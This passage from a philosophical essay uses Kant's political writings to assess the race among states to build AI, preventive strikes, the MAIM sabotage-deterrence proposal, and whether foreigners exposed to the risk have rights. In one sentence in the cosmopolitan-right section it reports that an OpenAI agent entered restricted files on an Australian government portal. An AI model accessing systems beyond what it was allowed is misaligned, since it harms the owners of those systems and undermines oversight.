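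In a 2008 article, B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka share Kleingeld's view that Kant's ideal is a state of states, but they read the *Doctrine of Right* as allowing states to compel one another to enter it, much as individuals may compel one another to enter a state. Laschet, in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*, cites a passage that supports them, §53 (6:343), where Kant mentions a right of states to compel each other to leave the condition of war and set up a constitution that will secure lasting peace.

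Laschet also doubts that states deserve the protection that Kant gives them, because a person has moral autonomy by nature, while a state is an artificial product of history. He argues that as long as states remain lawless towards each other, their citizens' rights are only provisional, since a war could destroy those rights. This weakens Kleingeld's argument, because a people that stays outside common law in order to protect its self-government leaves that self-government insecure.

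Kleingeld's reading has better support in other parts of the treatise. The right to compel in §53 belongs to what Kant calls right after war, so he may mean only that states can press one another to make a lasting peace once they have fought. That is a much weaker right than a right to attack a peaceful neighbour to make it join a union. In §54 Kant describes a federation that states can renounce at any time, and in §61 a congress that neighbouring states are free to join. But the *Doctrine of Right* omits the 1795 argument that states have outgrown coercion, so Byrd and Hruschka could be right that Kant no longer relied on it.

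Other scholars dispute parts of this shared account. Kleingeld thinks the federation Kant proposed in 1784 was coercive, but *Kant's 'Bund'* (Katz 2018) defends reading it as voluntary. Capps and Rivers reject Kleingeld's interpretation of the half-sentence about coercion. They think law can exist among republics without a global state, in which case Kant's theory contains no world federation that states could be forced to join.

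The evidence favours Kleingeld on the peace essay and is less clear on the later treatise. But even if she is right about both, her argument protects a people's power to govern itself, and that power does not obviously include endangering people elsewhere. The farmer's country could accept that nobody may force the United States into a federation and still insist that the United States either share a rule about AI or remove the danger. Kleingeld would disagree, because she denies that states have any equivalent of the individual's right to say "join me or leave me alone". Kant's footnote is evidence against her, because he applies it to a person "or a people", though he may have been thinking of peoples that had not yet formed a state.

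Her warning about coercion is most useful when strong states are the ones coercing. She quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who proposed that the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, could agree on a world state and compel everyone else to join. The United States and China, which had caused the danger from AI, could do something similar by writing rules together and imposing them on every other country. There would then be a common law of AI, and the farmer's country would have to obey it even though it had been willing to accept a shared law from the beginning.

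## Racing, arming and striking first

Governments that race to build AI usually say that a rival will build it first if they hold back. Eighteenth-century European rulers gave much the same reason for their standing armies. Kant's third preliminary article for perpetual peace (8:345) requires such armies to disappear completely in time.

### Armies, treasure and AI

Kant argues that an army always ready for war threatens neighbouring states, whatever its commanders intend. Those states arm in response, and because each wants more soldiers than the others, the competition has no limit. Peace eventually becomes more expensive than a short war, and governments attack to get rid of the cost. Kant also thinks that a state which hires men to kill and die uses them as tools, though he does not object to citizens training voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

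Kant adds that a hoard of money would have the same effect as an army. Other states would see it as a threat of war and attack first if they could easily find out how large it was. A state can fight with armies, alliances or money, and he suspects that money is the most reliable.

AI is more like a treasury than a standing army. An army has few uses outside war, but a treasury can pay for roads or cannon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so anyone checking a limit on military AI would also have to look into a country's economic secrets. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so the hospital can repair them can also find flaws in an enemy's power grid. If Article 3 covered everything that might strengthen a state in war, it would also forbid steelworks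 and engineering schools.

Article 4 offers a better way to draw the line, which is by use. It forbids states to borrow for their rivalries abroad (section 5), but Kant does not object to a government borrowing to mend roads or to store grain against bad harvests. By that standard, a health ministry that buys AI to read X-rays is not arming, while a defence ministry that orders AI agents to plan military campaigns plainly is. The most capable general models fall in between, because the same training run serves both civilian and military uses. In such cases a government's own words can count against it. When the White House describes dominance in AI as a national security imperative, foreigners can reasonably treat even its civilian programme as partly an armament.

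Kant thought that uncertainty about a state's treasure discouraged preventive attacks, but uncertainty about AI may encourage them. Data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, but outsiders cannot tell from the buildings what the models inside can do. A frightened government could assume the worst and attack a rival over an ability the rival does not have.

Kant demands immediate compliance with some of his preliminary articles, but under the third he lets governments disarm gradually, provided that they keep the article's purpose in view. He rules out indefinite delay, mocking the emperor Augustus for promising things by the Greek calends, a date that did not exist. So Kant would not condemn a state merely for having a military AI programme while its neighbours each have one too. But a government that speeds up its programme is arming, so the allowance for gradual disarmament does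 not cover it.

### Whether a rival's race is a reason to race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual defence of racing as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table, the first number is the government's gain and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Government races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

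The government does better by racing whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate the value of racing, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control and a preventive war started by the side that expects to lose. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Suppose, for illustration, that these corrections lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and of racing together from 2 to 1. Each side now does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing only 2.5, but if its rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. A government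 in this position has a strong reason to find out what its rival wants and to influence it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be warranted against a rival certain to race, but they think no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

A gloomier article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's victory more. Both keep going because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This may well describe how officials think, but it is a weak justification, because a country that becomes extinct also loses its sovereignty. The gamble makes sense only if defeat is nearly as bad as extinction, or if extinction is much less likely than defeat.

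The table does not include the farmer. A government might answer that it is racing partly for her sake, because a careless rival would endanger her more. Whether that is true depends on what happens to the rival's programme. Suppose the rival's system has a 4 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if the government stays out. If both race and both finish, haste raises the rival's figure to 5 per cent and the government adds an independent 3 per cent. The total is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9 per cent. If the government finishes first and stops the rival in time, the farmer faces only the government's 3 per cent.

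Let *p* be the chance that the government stops the rival. Racing lowers the farmer's risk only if 3*p* + 7.85(1 − *p*) is less than 4, which requires *p* to be above about 0.79. With these invented figures, a government less sure than that of stopping its rival would increase her risk by racing. A government that could stop the rival's programme that reliably would still need to explain why it had to build its own first.

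In the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:385), Kant accuses politicians of "probabilism", a term taken from a Catholic doctrine that let people act on a merely probable opinion. These politicians invent evil intentions for other states, or treat the likelihood that another state will become dominant as a legal ground for undermining it while it is still at peace. American officials have not invented China's interest in AI (section 2). But in July 2025 many people in Washington were already talking as if a race to AGI had begun, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still thought it had not. A government that races because its rival might be racing can cause that rival to start.

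### Two texts on the formidable power

In one book, Kant seems to allow a state to attack a rival that really is about to become overwhelmingly strong, before the rival does anything, but in another he seems to forbid it.

In §56 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:346), Kant allows states in the state of nature to strike first. They have no court, so they may go to war to pursue their rights when they believe that another state has injured them. Another state's preparations for war can give them a right of prevention (*ius praeventionis*), and so can the mere growth of its power, once it has acquired enough territory to be formidable. Kant says the stronger state injures the weaker by its condition alone, before it acts, and in the state of nature an attack on it would be legitimate. He bases the right to a balance of power on this.

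In the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:384), published two years before the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant denies that weaker states may join forces to attack a neighbour that has grown formidable but has not harmed them. He argues that if they announced such a policy, the great power would strike first or break up their alliance by setting its members against one another. Because the policy would bring on the evil it was meant to prevent, he concludes that it is unjust.

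The later *Doctrine of Right* gives no sign that Kant changed his mind, though that would be the simplest explanation of the difference. Its conclusion (6:354) contains his most famous sentence on the subject, that there shall be no war. Luciano de Faria Brasil's doctoral thesis, *Paz, guerra e intervenção no pensamento de Kant* (2019), compares several attempts to explain the difference and notes that Byrd and Hruschka give priority to the *Doctrine of Right*. Brasil himself concludes that Kant condemns war morally but tolerates it in a few cases, including preventive self-defence, and with limited means, as long as the law between states remains provisional.

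In *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, Susan Shell (2005), a political theorist at Boston College, argues that Kant was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people tend to think, and she does not try to explain §56 away. She quotes §42, where Kant says that nobody has to wait for sad experience of a neighbour's hostility before coercing someone who already threatens him by his nature. On her reading, war's rightful purpose for Kant is self-preservation, and each state may decide what this requires as long as it leaves room for trust afterwards. A reader who follows Shell could take the appendix as rejecting a standing policy of attacking whoever grows strong, and §56 as allowing force against a particular threat. That fits the appendix better than it fits §56, which says that growth alone can be enough.

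In *Kant and the Law of War*, Ripstein argues that war is wrong because it is wrong to enter or remain in a condition in which force decides everything, and that this wrong supplies the standard for judging both why states go to war and how they fight. By that standard, the phrase "legitimate in the state of nature" in §56 sounds less like approval. A state that attacks a neighbour for being strong lets force decide how strong anyone may be, and states have a duty to escape the condition in which force decides.

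Kant's introduction to his examples offers a further solution, probably the best. Just before he discusses the formidable power (8:383), he says that the right of nations, as public right, presupposes some lawful condition between states, such as a lasting free association. Where there is none, states have only private right. So §56 may describe what states can do when they share no rules, and the appendix what they can do once they have begun to live under common rules. The weakness is that European states had no such association in 1795, and Kant applied the test to them anyway.

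If it is correct, the right of prevention shrinks as states come to have more law in common, and modern states have a good deal of it, at least on paper. Rigstad (2015), in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, explains that international law now allows war only as a defence against aggression that is under way or imminent. This is a much narrower permission than the one in §56. A state that accepted this rule and then attacked a rival because its AI was too advanced could not easily claim to be in a pure state of nature.

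The choice between these readings matters less for the racing government than it seems. Even on the most permissive one, §56 gives a state a right to use force against the formidable power, but no right to endanger people in other countries along the way. The government could cite it to support an attack on its rival's data centres, but would need another argument for exposing the farmer to risk. Racing also makes the government itself formidable, which gives its rival and every other state the same right against it. In §57, Kant says that a state may fight to keep what belongs to it, but not to acquire power that would threaten others. A decisive strategic advantage is perhaps the clearest example of such power.

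### What the publicity test can show

Kant used his publicity test to reject the attack on the formidable power. Under this test, a policy that affects other people's rights is unjust if making it public would defeat it (8:381). He reasons that if I have to hide my plan because everyone would oppose it, they can only oppose it because it threatens them all with injustice. In his example, a ruler who wants to break a treaty says that he made the promise as sovereign, but that he is also the state's highest official and as such must put its welfare first. If he announced this reasoning beforehand, no other state would make a treaty with him.

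The test applies to policies, so it does not forbid all secrecy. Detectives can openly say that they search suspects' homes without notice when a judge has issued a warrant, even though publishing the address of tomorrow's raid would lead the suspects to leave.

Passing the publicity test proves very little. Kant warns that we may not conclude that a policy is just because its author can announce it, since whoever has decisive power has no need to hide anything (8:385). The owner of the only well in a desert can post extortionate prices openly, because thirsty travellers will pay them however much they object. Whether a policy passes the test depends on what would happen if other people knew about it, and that depends partly on how strong they are. This is a problem for applying the test to AI, because the states most likely to endanger everyone also have the least to fear from everyone's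 objections.

At the end of the appendix (8:386), Kant adds the positive principle that policies which *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. He explains it in a few lines and leaves further discussion for another occasion.

### Three policies a government might announce

If a government announced that it would race until it could dominate every other state, its rivals would speed up, steal its models or attack its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) "can be considered an act of war", and that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use it peacefully. The policy therefore fails Kant's publicity test, at least for a government that others can still stop.

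A government with an unbeatable lead could safely announce the same policy. The policy would then pass the publicity test, but that would not make it any better. The test of equal liberty (section 3) does not have this weakness, because at most one state can dominate all the others, even if it does so openly.

The White House has openly called for global technological dominance (section 2), and no disaster has followed. An official could say, perhaps rightly, that this means better products and a stronger defence, which is far less than ruling the world. Publicity cannot show which policy a government is really following, and other states will judge by what it builds.

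Racing only until there is a treaty is easier to defend. Announcing this policy does not defeat it, and might even help, because the rival learns it could end the race by signing. But the rival can make the same announcement, and both can then race for years while each waits for terms it likes. Some governments might secretly intend to negotiate only once they were ahead. That version fails because they could not admit it without removing the rival's reason to wait. It also resembles what Kant forbids in his first preliminary article, a peace treaty signed with a secret reservation about a future war.

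A government could show that it meant the honest version by publishing its terms now, including the inspections it would accept at its own data centres and the point at which it would stop. It would then pass the test, but whether the farmer has to put up with the danger while the diplomats talk is a separate question (section 8).

A policy of sabotaging any rival that comes close to superintelligence is the nearest of the three to Kant's own example. If a few small states announced it, the great power would disperse its computers, guard them better and perhaps punish the small states for the threat. If another great power announced it, the rival might instead decide not to start a project that it expected to lose. So the same policy fails the publicity test when weak states adopt it and passes when strong ones do, which is a problem for anyone who treats the test as a complete theory of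 justice between states.

Much also depends on whether the government would apply the policy to itself. If it intends to stop everyone else and finish its own system, it is still racing for dominance. A policy that bars everyone, including the state that announces it, from finishing such a system alone has a better chance of general agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a mutual policy of this kind with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain, its premise is that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into total dominance, but would threaten to sabotage the rival's project.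 The proposal aims to make that response more orderly.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. This could give one state an overwhelming lead, or produce a system that no state controls. Governments would make clear in advance how they would respond, and would escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such steps, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States would also let one another inspect their facilities, to prevent attacks on data centres used only to answer customers' questions.

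Nuclear deterrence threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks. MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded, so Hendrycks and Khoja think critics who judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence are mistaken.

Hendrycks and Khoja also report and answer other objections. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. David Abecassis worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months or years. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states cannot see one another's progress well and may face sudden jumps in ability.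 Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but blame this danger on the AI race rather than on MAIM.

That last reply is only partly convincing. Poor visibility is dangerous in any race, but it is worse when everyone has promised to attack based on what they see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that such an arrangement is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, but that states could increase both. The Lowy Institute's article doubts that deterrence of any kind will work. If the first to finish wins everything, each government has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop its rival from deploying one first.

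Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the bid for dominance instead, and that sabotage is self-defence. Their answer is close to Kant's idea that coercion is rightful when it hinders a hindrance to freedom (section 1), and in the clearest cases they seem to be right. If one state really were about to gain control over all the others, another state that cut the power to the first state's data centre would be protecting everyone's independence, including the farmer's.

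Real cases would be less clear. Suppose American intelligence concludes that a Chinese laboratory has begun a recursion, and the laboratory says it is only searching for drugs. Both may be sincere. Under MAIM, the United States decides whether China has crossed the line and then enforces its own verdict, so each side is still judge in its own case. From a Kantian point of view, then, the inspections are the best part of the proposal, though they get the least attention. They would replace one side's suspicions with findings that both could check.

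Kant's rules about the means of war raise more difficulties. His sixth preliminary article (8:346–347) forbids a state at war to use assassins or poisoners, to break terms of surrender or to incite treason in the enemy's country. In §57 he also rules out using spies and spreading false news. He argues that such methods destroy the trust enemies need to make peace. Without that trust they would fight a war of extermination, which could bring peace only over "the vast graveyard of the human race". He also thinks that states that use these methods in wartime keep using them afterwards.

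MAIM would rely heavily on spying. Bribing an engineer to corrupt a training run would be very like inciting treason. Poisoning a rival's model could also endanger bystanders, because engineers unaware of the tampering might release a system that behaved in ways nobody intended. An open cyberattack on a cooling plant, after a public warning, would be much easier to reconcile with Kant's rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Kant would dislike this, because in §56 he requires something like an agreement between enemies, in which one side declares war and the other accepts. He compares retaliating without first seeking satisfaction peacefully to starting a war without declaring it. Sabotage that a government means to deny looks like a case of this.

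Under Kant's positive principle, policies that need publicity to work agree with right. MAIM needs publicity because a secret threat deters nobody. But a robber also has to announce his threat before his victim will hand over the purse, so the principle would justify robbery if it covered every policy that needs publicity. Kant's explanation suggests a narrower reading, on which publicity has to achieve its purpose by removing distrust. On this reading, the principle supports MAIM's mutual inspection but not its threat of sabotage, which works by fear.

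The strongest Kantian argument for the proposal is that it is temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to last for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They doubt that wary rivals would agree to a halt without a way to enforce it. Kant says in §57 that states at war must fight in a way that leaves them able to enter a lawful condition afterwards. A state could come fairly close to that standard if it first offered its rival a common limit, accepted the same limit and inspections itself, and threatened only open attacks, and only on machines. Smaller countries would still have no say in the limit. The farmer might be safer, but her safety would depend on an understanding between two governments that she could not influence.

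### Whether a racing state is an unjust enemy

Calling a rival an unjust enemy would have serious consequences, because Kant says in §60 (6:349) that a state may use any permissible means against such an enemy, to whatever degree its strength allows.

Racing for world domination fits Kant's definition of an unjust enemy (section 5), because peace would be impossible if every state tried to dominate all the rest. Racing out of fear fits less well. If every state armed because its neighbours were arming, the world would resemble the Europe of 1795, and Kant gave those governments time to disband their armies without calling them all unjust enemies. His definition also requires a state to have expressed its will in words or deeds, so a rival's suspicions are not enough.

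Soon after introducing the category of the unjust enemy, Kant weakens it by remarking that "an unjust enemy in the state of nature" is a pleonasm, because the state of nature is itself a condition of injustice. Shell took her subtitle from this remark. Two superpowers that refuse any common limit are both already in the wrong, so neither is well placed to call the other an unjust enemy.

The label could also become an excuse for racing. Brasil reads Kant as permitting states to remove an unjust enemy from the state of nature by force and have it adopt a new constitution, so that the number of republics grows. Officials who believe that the survival of the free world depends on beating China to superintelligence might find this reading attractive. But Kant's text does not fully support them. The offender's people may adopt a constitution less inclined to war, but other nations may only take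 away the offender's power to do wrong (section 5). For an AI programme, that would mean shutting it down. Kant does not say that the states that shut it down may then complete such a programme themselves.

### Whether necessity excuses or permits the race

A government may accept all of this and still say that it has no choice. Kant discusses this plea of necessity in the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right* (6:235–236), using the case of the shipwrecked man and the plank (section 1). He distinguishes this case from force against an unjust attacker, which is permitted, and complains that jurists mistake acts that cannot be punished for acts that are right.

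A government that sabotages a dangerous rival can try to plead self-defence, but one that endangers the farmer by racing can plead only necessity, because she has attacked nobody. On Kant's account, necessity could at most excuse the government, and even an excuse would be hard to establish. In his example, a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another, equally innocent man off a plank goes unpunished, because no penalty could frighten him more than drowning does. Officials who approve an AI budget face no such immediate danger. They have years to consider alternatives, the disaster they fear is uncertain, and the race might bring about a worse one. A law that threatened them with prison for reckless approvals could very well change their minds.

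The hardest case is a rival tyranny that really would use superintelligence to rule everyone, including the farmer. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:378–379), Kant defends the old saying that justice must be done though the world perish, but softens "the world" to "all the rogues in the world". He adds that having fewer wicked people will not end the world. That is little comfort when the fear is that the wicked will win because others held back.

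But Kant allows states to resist conquest. He takes the saying to mean that rulers must never deny anyone their right, whether out of ill will or out of sympathy for someone else. A state forced into war may use any means of defence except treacherous ones (§57). A threatened government has options that don't require building the same dangerous system. It could guard its own models against theft, repair the software its hospitals and power stations depend on, and form alliances. On the more permissive reading of §56, it could also attack the tyranny's programme directly as a last resort.

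All of them could still fail, leaving a faster race as the only way to stop the tyranny. Kant's theory implies that the government would wrong the farmer even then. Many people would think that it should race anyway, and that a theory which calls this a wrong asks too much of governments in an emergency. A Kantian can reply that emergencies are easy to declare, and that the officials declaring this one would be the same people who wanted to race. Before anyone accepted their plea, they would have to show that their rival had refused their offer of a limit binding on both sides.

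## What cosmopolitan right requires of states that endanger foreigners

The farmer's own government may decide not to object to the risk, perhaps because the racing government has promised it cheap access to AI. She would then need a complaint that does not depend on her government. Cosmopolitan right (section 1) might provide one, because it covers individuals as well as states. But Kant wrote only a few pages about it, mostly on travellers and colonists, and the farmer, who has never left her village, is neither.

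### The right to visit

In the Third Definitive Article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:357–360), Kant limits cosmopolitan right to hospitality, which he defines as a stranger's right to arrive in another country without meeting hostility. The inhabitants may turn him away if this would not cause his death, but they may not treat him as an enemy as long as he behaves peacefully. He needs a special agreement to claim board and lodging, and without one he may only present himself and propose dealings such as trade. Kant's examples of violators are the coastal peoples of North Africa who robbed ships and enslaved stranded sailors, and desert nomads who robbed travellers.

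Kant bases the right on the common possession of the earth. People on a globe cannot avoid one another forever (section 4), and nobody originally had a better claim than anyone else to a particular spot. In §62 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:352), he explains that the nations form a community of possible physical interaction, in which each may offer to deal with any other, and not that they once owned the land jointly.

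*Common Possession of the Earth and Cosmopolitan Right*, by Alice Pinheiro Walla, retells a comparison from the earlier tradition of Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, in which knights take seats on a first-come basis. No knight owns his seat, but once he has sat down, another knight who wants it may not pull him out.

In *Kant's Cosmopolitan Law*, Kleingeld (1998) thinks common possession justifies only part of the right to hospitality. Most land now belongs to someone, and it is not obvious why people's equal access to it in the past should protect a sailor washed up on a private beach. She argues that Kant could have derived the whole right from innate freedom. A visitor who makes an offer that people can refuse takes nothing from them, so he does them no wrong. But if their refusal would destroy him, it would destroy his freedom too. This version suits the farmer's case better because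 she is not asking for access to anyone's land.

### Conquest disguised as trade

Much of the article is about Europeans who abused the right to visit. Kant says the trading states of Europe treated visiting a country as the same thing as conquering it. They regarded America, the Spice Islands and the lands of black Africans as ownerless because they "considered the inhabitants nothing at all". In India they brought in soldiers on the pretext of founding trading posts, then stirred up wars and caused famine. He thinks China was wise to let such visitors approach its coast but not enter, and Japan was wise to admit only the Dutch and keep them almost as prisoners.

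In §62 (6:353) Kant adds that settlers may live near another people without its consent only if they stay far enough away not to interfere with its use of the land. Where hunters or herders need large areas of open land, settlers must obtain a contract, and they may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what they are giving up. Some of Kant's contemporaries defended taking land by force, saying it would civilise the inhabitants or give Europe somewhere to send its criminals. Kant answers that good purposes do not remove the injustice of the means.

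He also considers a stronger defence, that without some initial violence the whole earth would still be lawless. He compares this to the excuse of revolutionaries and rejects both, since they amount to "being unjust once and for all, in order thereafter to found justice". A government racing to superintelligence might similarly ask the world to accept a few dangerous years, promising that AI will then cure diseases and keep the peace for everyone, including the farmer. Kant would reject this argument even if the promise were sincere.

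### Narrow and broad readings

Meckstroth (2018), in *Hospitality, or Kant's Critique of Cosmopolitanism and Human Rights*, reads the right narrowly, based on its history. Earlier thinkers had used hospitality to justify colonial wars. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, for example, argued that Spain could fight the American Indians because they had denied the Spanish entry. On Meckstroth's reading, Kant redesigned the right so that nobody could use it to start a war. Inhabitants may not attack peaceful traders as enemies, and traders may not call the inhabitants enemies for sending them away. The right only removes these pretexts, and it gives nobody a positive claim to enforce.

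Kyslan (2026), in *Kant's Condition of Hospitality*, reaches a similar view by thinking about ordinary travel. He sees hospitality as a minimal legal status for people who go abroad in peacetime to work, study or trade, and he thinks this status prevents conflict by making first contact less hostile.

Cosmopolitan right gives the farmer very little on either account. It would protect her if she flew to the racing country to protest and the border guards beat her, but it would not cover a danger that reaches her at home. It might cover some smaller wrongs by AI systems. Kyslan applies hospitality to companies that enter foreign markets, and Kant allows visitors to approach but not to enter uninvited. OpenAI's agent went well beyond approaching when it got into restricted files on an Australian government portal (section 1).

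Kant's wording favours the narrow reading, since the title of his article restricts cosmopolitan right to the conditions of hospitality. But his footnote on the three kinds of public right (8:349) is broader. There he says that individuals and states that influence one another count as citizens of "a universal human state", without mentioning travel.

Kleingeld's broad reading starts from this footnote. In 1800, the philosopher Wilhelm Traugott Krug objected that cosmopolitan right was only one problem within international law and did not deserve its own category. Kleingeld replies that international law protects states, while cosmopolitan right protects individual human beings. She thinks Kant limited cosmopolitan right in order to restrain colonial powers, and that these limits should not stop individuals from gaining further rights.

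Huber's doctoral thesis, *Kant and the Global Standpoint* (2017), starts from the fact that people, whom he calls "earth dwellers", have bodies and share a limited surface, so what each does can affect the others. They have a duty to seek terms with distant strangers that both sides can share, and Huber wants states to build this duty into their own institutions rather than leave it to a world government. His account fits AI well, because a dangerous AI programme affects distant strangers whether or not anyone travels. But he denies that it supplies ready-made solutions to global problems. On his account, the racing government should approach the farmer's country about the risk, but how much risk is acceptable remains open.

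Massimi (2023) offers the broadest reading in *Normative Foundations of Kant's Cosmopolitan Right*. She connects Kant's phrase about physical interaction with his theory of matter, in which bodies act on one another with equal and opposite forces. She argues that people have cosmopolitan rights because they belong to a community held together by a similar balance. She thinks this could support rights to food, education, clean water and the benefits of scientific progress, though she accepts that Kant never went beyond hospitality.

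Massimi also says that the physics gives only the form of the right and not its content, so it cannot show that the farmer has a right against AI risk. The racing government could even cite the right to scientific progress in its favour. But in a draft that Massimi quotes (23:139–143), Kant makes the idea of balance more precise by writing that equality means nobody has to bear more from another than the other has to bear from him. The farmer, however, has to bear a danger from the government that she could never impose in return.

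Meckstroth and Kyslan seem to be right about what Kant put into the article. Kleingeld and Huber are more persuasive about his reasons for it, and those reasons also apply to people who stay in their own country. Anyone who appeals to cosmopolitan right to object to an AI programme is therefore extending Kant's view and should say so.

### From the harbour to the farm

The best version of the extension might run as follows:

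1. Everyone has a right to be where nature or chance has put her, because people have to share one limited globe.
2. Foreign states must respect this right, as well as her own state.
3. A peaceful person at home has at least as much protection against a foreign state as a peaceful stranger at its border.
4. A state may not turn a stranger away if this would destroy him.
5. So a state may not decide by itself to expose a peaceful person at home to a serious danger of destruction.

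The first and fourth steps are Kant's own. He applies the second to strangers who arrive. The third is a reconstruction, but his treatment of colonialism supports it, since the people the Europeans conquered were at home. Meckstroth would object that these people already had provisional rights to defend themselves and their possessions, and that cosmopolitan right only took away a pretext for ignoring those rights. The farmer could accept this and rely on her innate right (section 3). Cosmopolitan right would still forbid the government to treat that right as less important because she is a foreigner.

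The last step is harder, because it moves from refusals that kill people to decisions that only might kill them. Kant says the stranger must not suffer *Untergang*, or destruction, which could suggest that the outcome has to be certain. But Kleingeld reports that one of Kant's drafts (23:173) gives the example of a ship that seeks shelter from a storm in a foreign harbour. A harbour master who sends the ship back out does not know that it will sink, since many ships survive storms. If he acts wrongly even when the crew gets home, the wrong must lie in exposing them to the danger. Similarly, Kyslan explains that the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to return people to places where their life or liberty would be threatened, so nobody has to prove that they would certainly die.

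The government could reply that its AI programme is far less dangerous than a storm. A harbour master may send a ship out in a stiff breeze, although a few ships sink in those too. This is a fair point, and it brings back the problem of how much risk is too much (section 3). But the comparison also understates the farmer's case, because the harbour master did not cause the storm, whereas the government is creating the danger. If a state may not leave foreigners to a storm it did not cause, it can hardly be free to create a comparable danger for them.

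Saying that its data centres stand on its own land doesn't help the government much either, since the harbour also belongs to someone. Kleingeld compares the sailors' claim with the taxes that Kant lets a state raise for its poor (6:326), where owners also have to give up some control over their property because other people's survival depends on it. The farmer asks for less than the sailors, since she does not want to use the government's property, only not to be endangered by it.

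The argument relies on the rule about destruction, so it does not have to show that the government is hostile to the farmer. A harbour master who sends a ship away to its destruction breaks that rule even if he does so politely and with regret. Hostility would be difficult to show. Mieth, in *Kant, Migration, and the Cosmopolitan Right Not to Be Treated with Hostility*, separates hostile actions, which concern law, from hostile attitudes, which concern ethics, and treats indifference as a different wrong from hostility. The officials who approve the AI programme do not hate the farmer, and most have probably never thought about people like her. Their attitudes would not count under Right anyway, and building a data centre is not an obviously hostile action.

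### Visitors and conquerors

Visitors ask to enter a country, and its people can refuse. China could keep European traders at the coast, but no country could be sure of keeping out an engineered disease or an AI system spreading through the world's computers. The government racing to build AI has not asked the farmer's country for permission and has left it no way to refuse. In this respect it is more like the conqueror than a visitor. If it weighs only the deaths of its own citizens, it also resembles those Europeans who thought the inhabitants counted for nothing.

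The comparison is limited because conquerors want something from the people they invade, such as land or labour, while the racing government wants nothing from the farmer and would prefer that the danger miss her. She will also probably keep her freedom, which a conquered people has already lost.

A closer parallel would be a merchant captain who suspects plague aboard and lands his crew without telling the port. He comes in peace and hopes that everyone will stay healthy, but he has made a decision that belonged to the town. Under Kant's rules, the town could have refused him entry if it had known. The farmer knows about the danger, or could find out, but has no way to keep it out.

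### A violation felt everywhere

Kant's best-known sentence about cosmopolitan right seems to apply to global dangers. Near the end of the article, Kant writes that contact between peoples has increased so much that "a violation of rights in one part of the earth is felt everywhere" (8:360). This need not mean that every wrong with distant effects violates the rights of everyone it affects.

Kant's statement that a violation of right in one place on earth is felt everywhere does not show that imposing a risk is itself a violation. He makes it just after describing how slavery on the sugar islands trained sailors for European warships, so he may mean that an injustice overseas eventually does damage elsewhere. Kleingeld takes the statement to be more about awareness, and uses it to support the idea of a worldwide public that learns of abuses and debates them. On both interpretations, a violation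 has already occurred before people elsewhere feel it.

In §62 (6:353), Kant explains that sea voyages and overseas settlements allow evil and violence in one place to be felt everywhere. He immediately adds that this possible abuse does not cancel people's right to visit other countries. So he does not think that an activity becomes wrong merely because its bad effects could spread around the world, since he would then have had to condemn sea voyages.

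In the peace essay, Kant uses the sentence to show that cosmopolitan right is not a fantasy. People's actions already affect one another across the whole earth, so they need law that covers the whole earth, and AI makes that need greater (section 5). The sentence gives the farmer a good reason to demand common law about AI, but she has to rely on the argument from the harbour to support the claim that the government is already wronging her.

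### Complaints that a government cannot make or drop

The law between states protects the farmer through her government, which leaves gaps. Her government might accept the risk in exchange for computer chips. If it joined the AI race, it would lose its own grounds for complaint (section 5). If it were a dictatorship, it might never have consulted her. On Kleingeld's reading of cosmopolitan right, she can still object in each case, because she holds the right as a human being and not as a citizen of her country.

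Stateless people can complain only under cosmopolitan right, since no government speaks for them. The same reasoning covers peoples who live without a state, such as the hunters and herders Kant defended. It also covers citizens of the rival power, such as a Chinese villager who has agreed to neither country's programme.

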